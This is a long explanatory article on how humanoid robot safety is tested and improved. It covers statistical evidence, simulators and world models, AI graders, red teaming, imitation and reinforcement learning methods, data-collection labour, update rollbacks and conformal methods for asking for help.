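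Hours that a robot spends behind barriers are much weaker evidence that it is safe around people. An arm that swings out unexpectedly hurts nobody if everyone is on the other side of the plexiglass, so a tester needs to know how long people were within the robot's reach. If that was 1% of the 65,000 hours, having no serious injuries in those 650 hours would show only that the serious injury rate with people in reach was below about one per 217 hours. Gao and colleagues therefore hold that claims about rare events need a count of exposures, which for a humanoid could be the number of times someone came close enough to be hit.

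### When trials aren't independent

All these calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect the next and that the trials don't share a hidden cause of failure. PIABOT G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour test, which would put its failure rate below about 0.13% if those assumptions held. But the tasks probably shared the same robot, floor and lighting, so the failure rate could be very different in another building.

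*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has robots do a series of jobs without resets between them. Each job starts from whatever state the last one left, so the paper argues that evaluators should either treat the whole run as one observation or correct for the dependence between jobs. If evaluators treated the whole run as one observation, PIABOT's 2,283 tasks would count as one observation.

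A standard correction accounts for partial correlation between trials. If a tester runs *n* trials in sessions of *m*, and results within a session have a correlation of ρ, the trials are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 100 trials in five sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 21 independent trials. The tester would usually learn more by testing the robot in another building than by running more trials in the same one.

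### What a software update does to old results

An update can change how a robot behaves even if nobody retrains its policy. Gu and colleagues tested an existing policy, π0.5, on a humanoid that had to carry a box from a bed to a table. When they tripled the number of steps the policy uses to refine each batch of movements, its score fell from 70% to 30%, possibly because each calculation took 40 milliseconds longer. With ten trials per setting, chance may explain part of the drop, but a maker can't assume that more computation will improve performance.

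Frequent updates also limit the evidence available for any one version. If the maker of the 1,000-robot fleet changed the policy every month, each version would run for about 600,000 hours. Even with no serious injuries, those hours could only show that the serious injury rate is below one per 200,000 hours. Hours from earlier versions help to the extent that the maker can show the new version behaves the same way. The maker can run both versions from the same starting conditions to catch a large drop in performance, but catching a small one takes hundreds of trials.

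### What belongs in a safety case

The safety case has to separate claims that rest on testing from claims that rest on the robot's design. Testing can support claims about frequent events, such as how often the robot completes a job, how often a person has to intervene and whether the robot notices people in poor light. Claims about rare and serious injuries have to rest mostly on design, for example on limiting the force of the arms or keeping people out of reach.

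Suppose trials with dummies in place of people show that the policy swings an arm hard at someone less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 hours of trials without such a swing. Suppose also that a separate force limiter fails less than once in 10,000 times it has to act, which engineers can check with 30,000 bench tests. If the two failures are independent, a hard swing should get past the limiter less than once in ten million hours. Showing this by watching complete robots would take about 30 million hours.

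The weak point of this argument is that it assumes the failures are independent. A faulty joint sensor could both cause the swing and prevent the limiter from detecting it, so whoever prepares the safety case has to look for shared causes like this one. Design evidence does have the advantage of remaining valid through many updates, because a new policy doesn't change the results for a force limiter that works separately from it.

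*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a protective design for a humanoid's work cell. It combines certified parts, including an emergency stop, a safety computer and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams. Engineers can assess this chain of parts with the established methods behind performance levels. The robot could still fall when the power goes off, so the safety case would also need to show that nobody can be standing where it might land.

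The maker has to write much of the safety case because it knows the design best, but it also wants to sell the robot. Having some employees train the policy and others score it reduces bias but doesn't remove this conflict of interest. An assessor from outside the company should choose some of the test conditions without warning the maker, and should see every attempt, including those the testers aborted. The assessor's fee shouldn't depend on approving the robot. The customer then needs to repeat some of the trials on its own site, with its own containers and lighting. Workers who will share the floor with the robot should help decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because it could fall on them.

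## Can simulation and AI graders replace tests on real robots?

A simulated humanoid can drop a container thousands of times overnight without breaking anything or hurting anyone, so developers want to do as much testing as possible in simulation. Software tests already help developers compare policies and find conditions in which a robot struggles. These tests can't yet establish how often a robot will fail on a real site, and they are least reliable for rare accidents, which take the longest to test for on real robots.

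Tests can use a physics simulator or a world model in place of the real world. A physics simulator calculates how objects move, using shapes, weights and friction values that people or their software tools have entered. A world model is a learned model that predicts, often as video, what will happen if the robot moves in a given way.

### Where physics simulators go wrong

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it works out which surfaces touch, calculates the forces between them and moves everything accordingly. It also draws the camera images that the policy uses to choose its next movements.

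Contact is the hardest part to calculate. Abuelsamen explains that a grasp involves many lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Under these conditions, some common methods add jamming forces that don't exist or fail to reach a solution. One comparison tested the longest time step at which a simulated hand could keep its grip on a capsule. The results differed by a factor of 500 across four simulators, though the researchers had written one of them. Simplified shapes also cause errors. For example, if a simulator treats a mug as a solid block, a finger can't reach inside it.

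Errors in simulated contact matter less for walking on flat ground than for gripping, because the feet make only a few contacts and the ground is far heavier than the robot. In a study that Abuelsamen cites, the choice of method for simulating contact hardly affected a four-legged robot's speed on flat ground, but some methods gave different results on rough, slippery terrain. A simulator may therefore test a humanoid's walking reasonably well but its grip poorly.

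Cloth, cables and bags are hard to simulate because they change shape when the robot touches them. *RoboLab* tests only rigid objects on tabletops, so its results are little help in predicting how well a robot would fold laundry. An arm pressing against a person is also hard to simulate, because people are soft.

Engineers can tune a simulator to match a particular robot. The robot maker X Square Robot did this for its benchmark X2Real (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). The company recorded the movements of real arms, replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted two control settings until the simulated arms followed the real ones to within millimetres. The report warns that the settings that best reproduce an arm's movement may not be the best for handling objects.

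### What world models miss

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that Google DeepMind built from its video generator Veo 2 and a large collection of robot recordings. The model takes images from the robot's four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, and predicts the next camera images. The policy responds to the predicted images, and the cycle repeats. Testers don't have to specify physical properties such as the stiffness of a cloth, and they can add a new object to the scene by describing it to an image editor.

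A predicted video can look realistic and still be physically wrong. In one clip, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The model has particular trouble with contact involving small objects. Its test episodes lasted only eight seconds, which is far too short to empty a dishwasher.

The training recordings are another source of error because they mostly show robots succeeding. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that existing world models predicted failed attempts less accurately than successful ones. A model trained on few missed grasps might show the object rising with the hand even when the gripper misses it, so a failed attempt would be counted as a success.

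To reduce this problem, Tu and colleagues altered successful movements, for example by changing when the gripper closed, and had their model, HF-WM, generate video of the results. They had no real videos of these attempts, so they rewarded the model for following the commanded movement and producing physically plausible video. HF-WM then predicted real failures more accurately, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome.

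Physics simulators and world models are both unreliable for events that their makers left out. In a physics simulator, a humanoid's knee fails only if someone has programmed that fault. A world model trained without examples of knee failure may show the robot walking on as usual after its knee fails.

### How closely simulated results match real ones

The table compares four studies that checked simulated results against results from real robots. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of results, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

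| Study | Substitute | Comparison with reality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboLab* | Physics simulator | Four policies | Same ranking; correlation 0.68 |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | Physics simulator | One policy on eight tasks | Correlation 0.74 for success rates |
| Choromanski and colleagues | World model | Eight policies on five tasks | Accurate ranking, but success rates too low |
| Tu and colleagues | World model | Six policies, 90 sessions each | Correlation 0.983 for success rates |

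*RoboLab* ran five policies, all trained on real recordings, ten times on each of 120 tasks in simulation. The best succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, or 15.3% when the instructions were vague. Four of the policies also had ratings from RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots, and they ranked in the same order in simulation. That is weak evidence, because a random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. RoboArena's ratings also only measure how policies compare with each other, so they can't confirm that 28.0% is the right success rate.

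X Square Robot advertises a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results, but that figure gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Without partial credit, the correlation was 0.74 overall and 0.96 on the five easier tasks. All these figures come from a single policy, so they indicate how well the simulator predicts which tasks are difficult, not which of two policies is better.

The largest gap between real and simulated success rates in *X2Real Technical Report* was on placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, which the robot did in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. In the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold after a failed attempt, which the policy couldn't handle. On a task with a spoon and a bowl, the rates were closer, at 100% in real trials and 80% in simulation. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one made ten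 tries in the example shown and had similar trouble in nearly every episode.

Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials. They also edited scenes to add a coloured cloth, extra toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built the same scenes in reality. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most. The videos also helped explain failures, such as when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but headed for a more familiar banana.

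HF-WM's correlation of 0.983 is the highest of the four, but its task was easier in one respect. The model received each session's full sequence of movements, whereas Google's policies had to react to the predicted images. If those movements came from the real run, as the description suggests, they contain clues about what happened, such as a second grasp after a missed first one. The test would then show that the model can work out the result of a recorded session, which is easier than predicting what an untested policy will do.

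All four comparisons used robot arms and not walking humanoids, so none of them tested whether a simulated fall resembles a real one.

### Why a correct ranking can hide a wrong failure rate

Suppose six robot policies succeed in 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of real trials, and a simulator predicts exactly half of each figure. The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real results, but it predicts that the best policy will fail 55% of the time when it really fails 10%. A developer could use these predictions to choose the best policy, but they would badly mislead an employer deciding whether that policy was good enough to use.

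An AI grader can produce the same kind of error. In the HF-WM study, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded. Suppose a grader passes a share *a* of failed attempts and fails a share *b* of successful ones. If the true success rate is *s*, the grader reports on average:

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*

If a grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every policy, its scores rise linearly with the true success rates, so the correlation between the two can stay near 1 even if the grader makes many mistakes. Suppose it marks 5% of successes as failures and 5% of failures as successes. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time then scores 93.2%, so its failure rate appears to be 6.8% instead of 2%. Even a perfect robot would appear to fail one time in 20. A grader can therefore be good enough to rank mediocre policies but too inaccurate to measure the failure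 rate of a very reliable one.

Six policies are also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.983 is about 0.85 to 0.998, using a standard approximation. Ninety sessions per policy are far too few to support a claim about serious injuries. Running the simulator for ten million hours wouldn't solve this unless it reproduced, at realistic rates, the faults and human behaviour that cause injuries.

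### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

A tester can use a small number of real trials to correct a success rate estimated from many simulated ones. Suppose a simulated humanoid succeeds in 70% of 1,000 container placements. The tester picks 50 of these scenes at random and recreates them for the real robot. The real robot succeeds in 40 of them, while the simulated robot had succeeded in 33, a difference of 14 percentage points. Adding this difference to 70% gives a corrected estimate of 84% for the real robot's success rate.

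The 50 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Whether the correction improves on this depends on how often the simulated and real results match for the same scene.

| | Close agreement | Poor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the same result in both | 43 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Only the real robot succeeded | 7 | 12 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeded | 0 | 5 |
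| Margin of error after correction | 10 points | 16 points |
| Real trials that would be equally precise | About 61 | About 24 |

With close agreement, the simulator saves the tester about 11 real trials. With poor agreement, she would do better to ignore it.

She can limit the damage by giving the simulator less weight when its results match real ones poorly. With the best possible weight and unlimited simulated trials, she needs only 1 − ρ² times as many real trials, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results scene by scene. If ρ is 0.9, 19 real trials give her as much information as 100 would without the simulator, but if ρ is 0.5, she needs 75. HF-WM's 0.983 can't be used as ρ because it compares the average results of six policies, and averages can match even when many individual results don't.

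The real trials also have to be a fair sample of the simulated scenes. Nobody will put a child beside a hot stove to measure the simulator's error, so testers can't confidently extend the correction to that scene.

### Red teaming

Random scenes rarely include the worst cases, so developers also search for those deliberately. In red teaming, people or models look for scenes and instruction wordings that make the robot fail, and engineers use the failures to guide retraining. The practice began in the military, where one group plays the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes that people and robots carry out red teaming together by challenging the assumptions behind a shared task.

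Researchers can use world models to test robots in dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk. Choromanski and colleagues used a language model to select scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where the danger depended on what the robot did next. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. These are individual examples, so they don't indicate how many dangerous scenes the world model would miss.

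Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to forecast failures without running the robot in the new conditions or even generating a video. Their method has three steps:

1. An image editor changes normal camera images, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person near the table.
2. The software measures how different each edited image is from the normal ones, using the policy's own internal representation of them.
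3. It flags the images that differ too much, and the predicted success rate is the share it doesn't flag.

The researchers set the threshold using each policy's known success rate in normal conditions. The two policies succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold flags about 35% of normal images.

They checked the forecasts with more than 500 real trials in 12 changed conditions. The correlation between predicted and real rankings of the conditions was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted this result, which people might not expect.

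Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was forecast to do worst. Retraining made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful under other lighting and table colours. They compared the retrained policy with the original, so some of the gain may have come from having more data of any kind.

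The method uses only the first images of each attempt and can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a container that is heavier than it looks. An average error of 19 points is acceptable for deciding where to collect more data, but far too large for approving a robot. Once engineers have retrained the policy on a scene, that scene is no longer a fair test of how the policy handles surprises, so the red team has to find new ones.

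### The testing that remains for people

People have to decide what counts as a failure before software can detect it. *RoboLab* scored one run as a success even though the robot dropped a milk jug outside the bin and put in an orange that nobody had asked for. The software can log such mistakes, but a person has to decide whether a customer would accept them. *RoboLab* also acknowledges that its scoring breaks down for open-ended requests such as "clean up all the laundry", which need human judgement.

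People also have to check the AI grader by scoring a random sample of the same videos without seeing its verdicts. If a robot succeeds 98% of the time, 200 videos will include only about four failures, too few to estimate what share of failures the grader misses. Testers can add recordings of known failures, especially borderline ones such as a container resting on the edge of the belt. Somebody also has to measure whatever a video can't show, such as how tight a screw is.

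Software can already produce many ordinary test scenes. In *RoboLab*, a language model arranges objects on a table and the simulator checks that they don't fall over. Unusual scenes are harder to automate, because the generator has to include something its makers may never have considered. Even in predictive red teaming, the researchers chose the 12 conditions themselves. Repair technicians and warehouse staff can suggest others from experience. They might know, for example, that one supplier's plastic wrap comes loose in cold weather and trails on the floor, where a walking robot could step on it.

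## How do people make the robots better, and what can go wrong?

When a walking humanoid slips on loose plastic wrap, engineers have to change what the robot's policy learns from, because a learned policy has no line of code about plastic wrap that they could correct. They can record people showing the right behaviour, correct the robot while it works, or let it practise and score the results. They then retrain the policy, and the new version may be worse at something the old one did well.

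### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which means copying a demonstrator. Each recording pairs what the sensors measured with what the person did next. The training software has the policy predict that next movement, compares the prediction with the recording, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

| Recording method | What it captures | What it lacks |
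|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own camera images and joint movements | A natural sense of touch and depth for the operator |
| Handheld gripper | A person's natural movements with a robot-like gripper | How the robot's arms and body would make the same movement |
| Video from a worn camera | Ordinary work with many objects | Forces, and any robot movement to copy |

Teleoperation records only movements that the robot's joints can make, but these movements are often clumsy. Nikita Rudin (2026) points out in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that operators can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect. The robot then learns to move the same way.

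Video is easier to collect but harder to use, because a human hand moves differently from a gripper and a worn camera shakes. For their world model, Tu and colleagues represented human hands and robot arms as the same kind of simple skeleton. They also subtracted the camera's own motion, so that a turn of the wearer's head wouldn't make a still cup appear to move. Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops policies for robots, has studied how models begin to transfer skills from human video to robots as the models get larger.

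### Why copying drifts

Suppose a robot puts its gripper a centimetre too far to the left and nudges a cup. The demonstrators never nudged the cup, so the policy has no example of what to do next and is more likely to make a bigger mistake. According to Physical Intelligence's web page *π∗0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time.

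Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic limit on how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a task, and ε the chance that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the demonstrator would meet. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the total cost *J* satisfies

*J*(robot) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*²ε

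The square appears because one early mistake can make every later decision wrong. The table shows the expected number of mistakes when ε is one in 1,000.

| Decisions in the task | If the robot never recovers from a mistake | If it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes in the middle column but only doubles them in the last one. The quadratic growth in the middle column is a worst case, and later research has found conditions that make the problem milder or more severe. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on task length. The proof requires a training score that heavily penalises a policy for giving the demonstrator's choice a low probability.

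That result applies better to choices from a list, such as words or chess moves, than to joint angles, which vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof covers policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current state. More varied demonstrations or planning movements in batches can prevent this growth. A robot that needs 50 joint commands a second uses 10,000 in a 200-second task, but a policy that plans 30 at a time makes about 330 decisions.

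Simchowitz and colleagues also show that in unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponentially growing errors in the worst case. An upright humanoid is unstable, which is a good reason to do as Figure does and train balance in simulation, where the controller can fall and try again.

### Corrections on the robot's own attempts

Ross and colleagues' solution, called DAgger, collects examples from the situations the robot gets itself into:

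1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

*J*(robot) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the robots themselves reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the cost grows in proportion to *T*. An expert can recover quickly from a dropped sock but perhaps not from a smashed glass, which can no longer be used to set the table. In the worst case *u* grows with *T*, and the limit is no better than for plain copying.

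The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for large neural networks. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition, where supplying the right answer is fairly easy. But a person can't look through thousands of camera images and write down the joint angles they would have chosen for each. Robot developers therefore often use human-gated DAgger, in which a teleoperator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The guarantee doesn't directly apply to this version, because the teleoperator corrects only the mistakes they notice.

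### A robot that also learns from practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe Physical Intelligence's method for combining demonstrations, corrections and practice, called Recap. The robot in the experiments was a fixed pair of arms with simple grippers and three cameras, so the results don't cover walking or balance. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers train a general policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They also train a value function, a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
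2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts a teleoperator steps in to correct mistakes.
4. The engineers retrain the value function on the new attempts and use it to mark every action as positive or negative. They mark all human corrections as positive.
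5. They retrain the policy on good and bad actions together, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, its policy always receives the "positive" mark, so it produces the kind of movement that led to progress in training.

The engineers can repeat the last three steps as often as they like. To see how the marks work, suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps before the robot picks up the espresso machine's filter holder. The grasp takes 50 steps, and the prediction drops to 320. The prediction fell by 80 in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the robot instead grips the holder at a bad angle in those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 420, the advantage is −70. The grasp then gets a negative mark, even though the robot fails only later, when it can't fit the holder into the machine.

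The next table compares the final policy with the one that had learned only from demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Gain from practice and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | About 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | More than twice the successes per hour; about half the failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | More than twice the successes per hour; about half the failures |
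| Build, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Twice the successes per hour |

The final success rates were above 90%, except for the button-up shirt. Practice can also fix a specific mistake. In a separate test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two older reinforcement learning methods, and both produced far fewer successful folds per hour than Recap.

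These are the maker's own results. The paper's longest demonstration was 13 hours of making espresso without a break, but the length of the run alone doesn't show how many cups went wrong. The method also takes a lot of human work. Box assembly used two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. If every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed in testing, the two rounds would have taken 320 hours of robot time, with a teleoperator watching for 120 of them. People also had to score the attempts and reset the scene.

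Corrections are less useful for small improvements. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections don't make the robot faster. Marking every correction as positive could therefore teach the robot to copy a person's clumsy recovery. *HELP* (2026) describes a newer method for humanoids, ROVE, that looks for the most valuable parts of imperfect corrections instead of treating them all as equally good.

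### From 16 robots to an academy of thousands

Robots can gather experience faster if they share it. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends its attempts to a central system that trains one policy for all the robots, using either human-gated DAgger or Recap. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports that a single policy trained this way on 16 two-armed robots had an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies the same idea with 96 robots.

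Tesla plans a much larger effort, with 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus humanoids practising a wide range of tasks and supplying data for the next version of the model, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. The company gets driving data from millions of its cars, but it has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. Its target is to build 20,000 robots a week, enough to supply them all in one week, but ETV Bharat reports that Elon Musk expects output to grow slowly at first.

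If 10,000 robots each practised for ten hours a day, they would produce 100,000 hours of experience daily, more than the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in Recap's first step. Most of it would be of little use without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Teslarati doesn't explain who or what will score the attempts, pick up dropped objects or repair the hands. Even if one person could look after 20 robots, 10,000 would need 500 people on every shift.

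### Is teleoperation a trap?

Rudin argues that the industry is building a permanent dependence on human demonstrations. He says teleoperation datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train today's language and vision models, and they can grow only as fast as people record them. People have to record another demonstration whenever a shelf moves or a new type of package arrives. If the robots always need this help, he says, companies might as well have people do the task directly. He would rather train policies by trial and error in simulation, where computers can run many attempts at once and reset them instantly.

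Rudin is co-founder and chief executive of Flexion, which is building this kind of simulation training for humanoids and recently raised $50 million. But Flexion also uses teleoperation. A caption in his article describes one of its humanoids as "trained in part with teleoperation".

Physical Intelligence argues that demonstrations define a new behaviour, corrections refine it, and practice makes it reliable. *Training General Robots for Any Task*, venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with the company's Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, adds that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the complexity of the physical world. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in this view because its models depend on real recordings.

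The best argument for demonstrations is that they give practice a starting point. In Recap, the robot finds better movements mainly through random variation and human corrections, which works only if its first policy is reasonable. A robot that had never fitted the filter holder into the machine would fail repeatedly, with little to indicate what to change. Simulation could supply the missing attempts for walking, but simulators still model cloth and delicate grips poorly.

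Rudin probably overstates the need for a new demonstration of every variation. With Recap, the robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in an unfamiliar home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that a later model enabled a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry-folding data from that robot. Rudin is right, however, that hours of footage are a poor measure of progress. Makers should publish how much human help each new task takes and whether that amount is falling. Physical Intelligence reports that including data from the robot company Weave in its model's initial training halved the human interventions per load of laundry. This shows that real-world data helps, but not that robots need less of it over time.

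### The people who record the data

Rudin writes that most of the people companies recruit for this work live in lower-wage economies. Some film household tasks, and the footage can also show the home. Others operate robots remotely or walk through workplaces wearing cameras. Start-ups in China, India, Europe and the United States sell the resulting data. Rudin doesn't say how many workers there are or what they earn. He argues that they deserve to know whether the aim is for the robots to work without them.

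Fernando Flores does a more technical version of this job for Encord, pouring coffee with robot arms. If each attempt takes two minutes including the reset, he would pour 240 cups in an eight-hour day, which could strain his arms and shoulders as other repetitive jobs do. The price Encord charges for the recordings doesn't indicate what he earns.

Pay can also affect what the robot learns. Sinha and colleagues warn that a badly designed collection process can lead workers to put the quantity of data ahead of its quality. Suppose a company pays for each accepted recording, and a worker can make 30 an hour with the mug always in the same place, or 20 if she moves it each time. Moving the mug cuts her pay by a third, although the varied recordings are far more useful for training the policy. She also has a reason to submit borderline attempts and avoid difficult objects. The company could instead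 pay by the hour, ask for specific new situations, and have someone review a random sample of the recordings.

### Why successful recordings teach little about danger

It makes sense for Flores to delete his spills if the policy simply copies what he does, because it would otherwise learn to spill. But a policy trained only on the remaining attempts has no example of coffee running towards a power socket, or of a person's hand reaching for the mug during the pour. Methods such as Recap can use the spilled attempts if somebody labels them as failures.

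Such labels may still leave out danger. Recap's reward counts only whether the attempt succeeded and how long it took. If an arm swings past someone's face and the shirt ends up neatly folded, the swing could get a positive mark for saving time. The people scoring the attempts have to score such an attempt as a failure, so their instructions need to cover how the robot did the job as well as the result.

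A team can film a robot near a mannequin's hand to record a dangerous situation without risking an injury, but a mannequin doesn't pull its hand back as a person might. Developers can also use images and videos of people from the web. Sinha and colleagues want developers to select this material carefully, because it can violate privacy, represent some groups poorly, and show bodies that move differently from the robot's.

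### When an update makes the robot worse

A policy stores all its skills in the same network, so training that improves one skill can damage another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Repeatedly retraining the latest version of a model could also make it drift, so Recap's developers started each round from the original general model. Even so, the box-building robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice, and improved on its starting point only after the second.

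Safe habits may be especially easy to lose. If demonstrators taught a robot to pause whenever a person's hand came near, a method that rewards speed could mark pausing as negative, because each pause takes time, and gradually train the robot not to pause. The robot's scores would rise, and nobody would notice the loss unless they tested for it.

Developers can reduce the risk by changing less of the network. *Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a comparison method that leaves the large VLA unchanged and trains a small policy alongside it. During data collection, an operator can switch between the two. A similar switch on a working robot would make it easy to return to the old behaviour.

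Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing new weights from activating them on a robot, which gives people several chances to reject an update. The maker first has to decide what to retest. If a robot has 50 skills and the maker wants to show that each fails less than 5% of the time, each skill needs about 60 trials without a failure. That is 3,000 trials for every update, or 50 hours at a minute each. A maker that updates its robots every week will probably have to retest only some skills. It should always retest the behaviours that protect people, then the tasks that customers use most, and then the tasks most similar to those in the new training data.

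Small drops in reliability are hard to catch. If the new version fails to pause for a hand one time in ten, 29 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails one time in 100, this takes about 300 trials. The team can run these trials with a mannequin. They can also feed old camera recordings to both versions and look for cases where the two choose different movements.

The maker then has to decide where to try the update first. A sensible choice is robots that work behind barriers, at a site where a technician is present and the staff have agreed to the trial. Ten robots, each working 600 hours a month, would together run for about 1,400 hours in a week. If nobody were seriously injured in that time, the maker could conclude only that the rate of serious injuries was below about one per 470 hours, so the trial is mainly useful for finding common faults.

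The team should set the rule for reverting to the old version before the trial starts, because people who have spent months on an update may be reluctant to withdraw it. A single blow to a person should be enough to trigger a reversion. A rule based on the number of interventions has to allow for chance. If the ten robots together normally need help ten times a week, they will need it 16 or more times in about one week in 20 by chance alone. Reverting at 16 would cause some false alarms, but it would also catch a doubling of the true rate within a week about 84% of the time.

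Someone at the site needs the authority to apply the rule without waiting for the maker. The robot should put down whatever it is carrying before it changes versions, and the old version has to work with any parts that technicians have replaced since. Going back to the old version may also restore the fault that the update was meant to fix. If the robot trips on plastic wrap under the old policy and ignores hands under the new one, the site should run neither around people until engineers have a third policy without either fault.

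## When should a robot ask for help, and how many robots can one person supervise?

Even a well-trained humanoid robot will sometimes face a situation it can't handle, such as two bowls on the counter when the instruction mentions one. If it asks for help, a person has to answer, so an employer saves labour only if that person can look after several robots. How many depends on how often the robots call, how long each call takes and whether many call at once. It also depends on whether they call when they should, because a robot that is confident but wrong won't ask for help.

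### How a robot can estimate that it is unsure

In many robots, a language model chooses the next step, and software can estimate how uncertain the model is. It can ask the model whether it is certain. It can ask for the next step 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time, and count how often the answers agree. Or it can read the probability the model gives each possible answer. These estimates are unreliable on their own because language models often give a high probability to a wrong answer.

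Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that turns the model's probabilities into a rule for when to ask. In their example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. The language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. The software adds a fifth option, which stands for anything not on the list.
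2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software records the probability it gives to each.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the right step isn't among the options, the person stops the robot.

To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues collected 400 calibration scenarios and marked the right option in each. Let *f* be the probability the model gave to the right option in one of these scenarios, and ε the failure rate the user will accept. The software calculates 1 − *f* for all *N* scenarios, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that value is *q*, the threshold is 1 − *q*.

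With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, the software takes the 341st value. If that value is 0.8, the threshold is 20%, which means the right option had a probability of at least 20% in 341 of the 400 examples. A robot that gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30% would ask for help, because both are above the threshold. If it gave them 90% and 5%, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl.

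This procedure, known as conformal prediction, guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks, counting those in which a person helps, if the tasks come from the same mix as the calibration examples. The guarantee holds because, under the method's assumptions, the robot can fail only when the right option falls below the threshold. Ren and colleagues set the threshold a little lower than in this example, so that the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for whichever 400 examples they collected. For a task with several steps, they score each example by the lowest confidence given to any of its right steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

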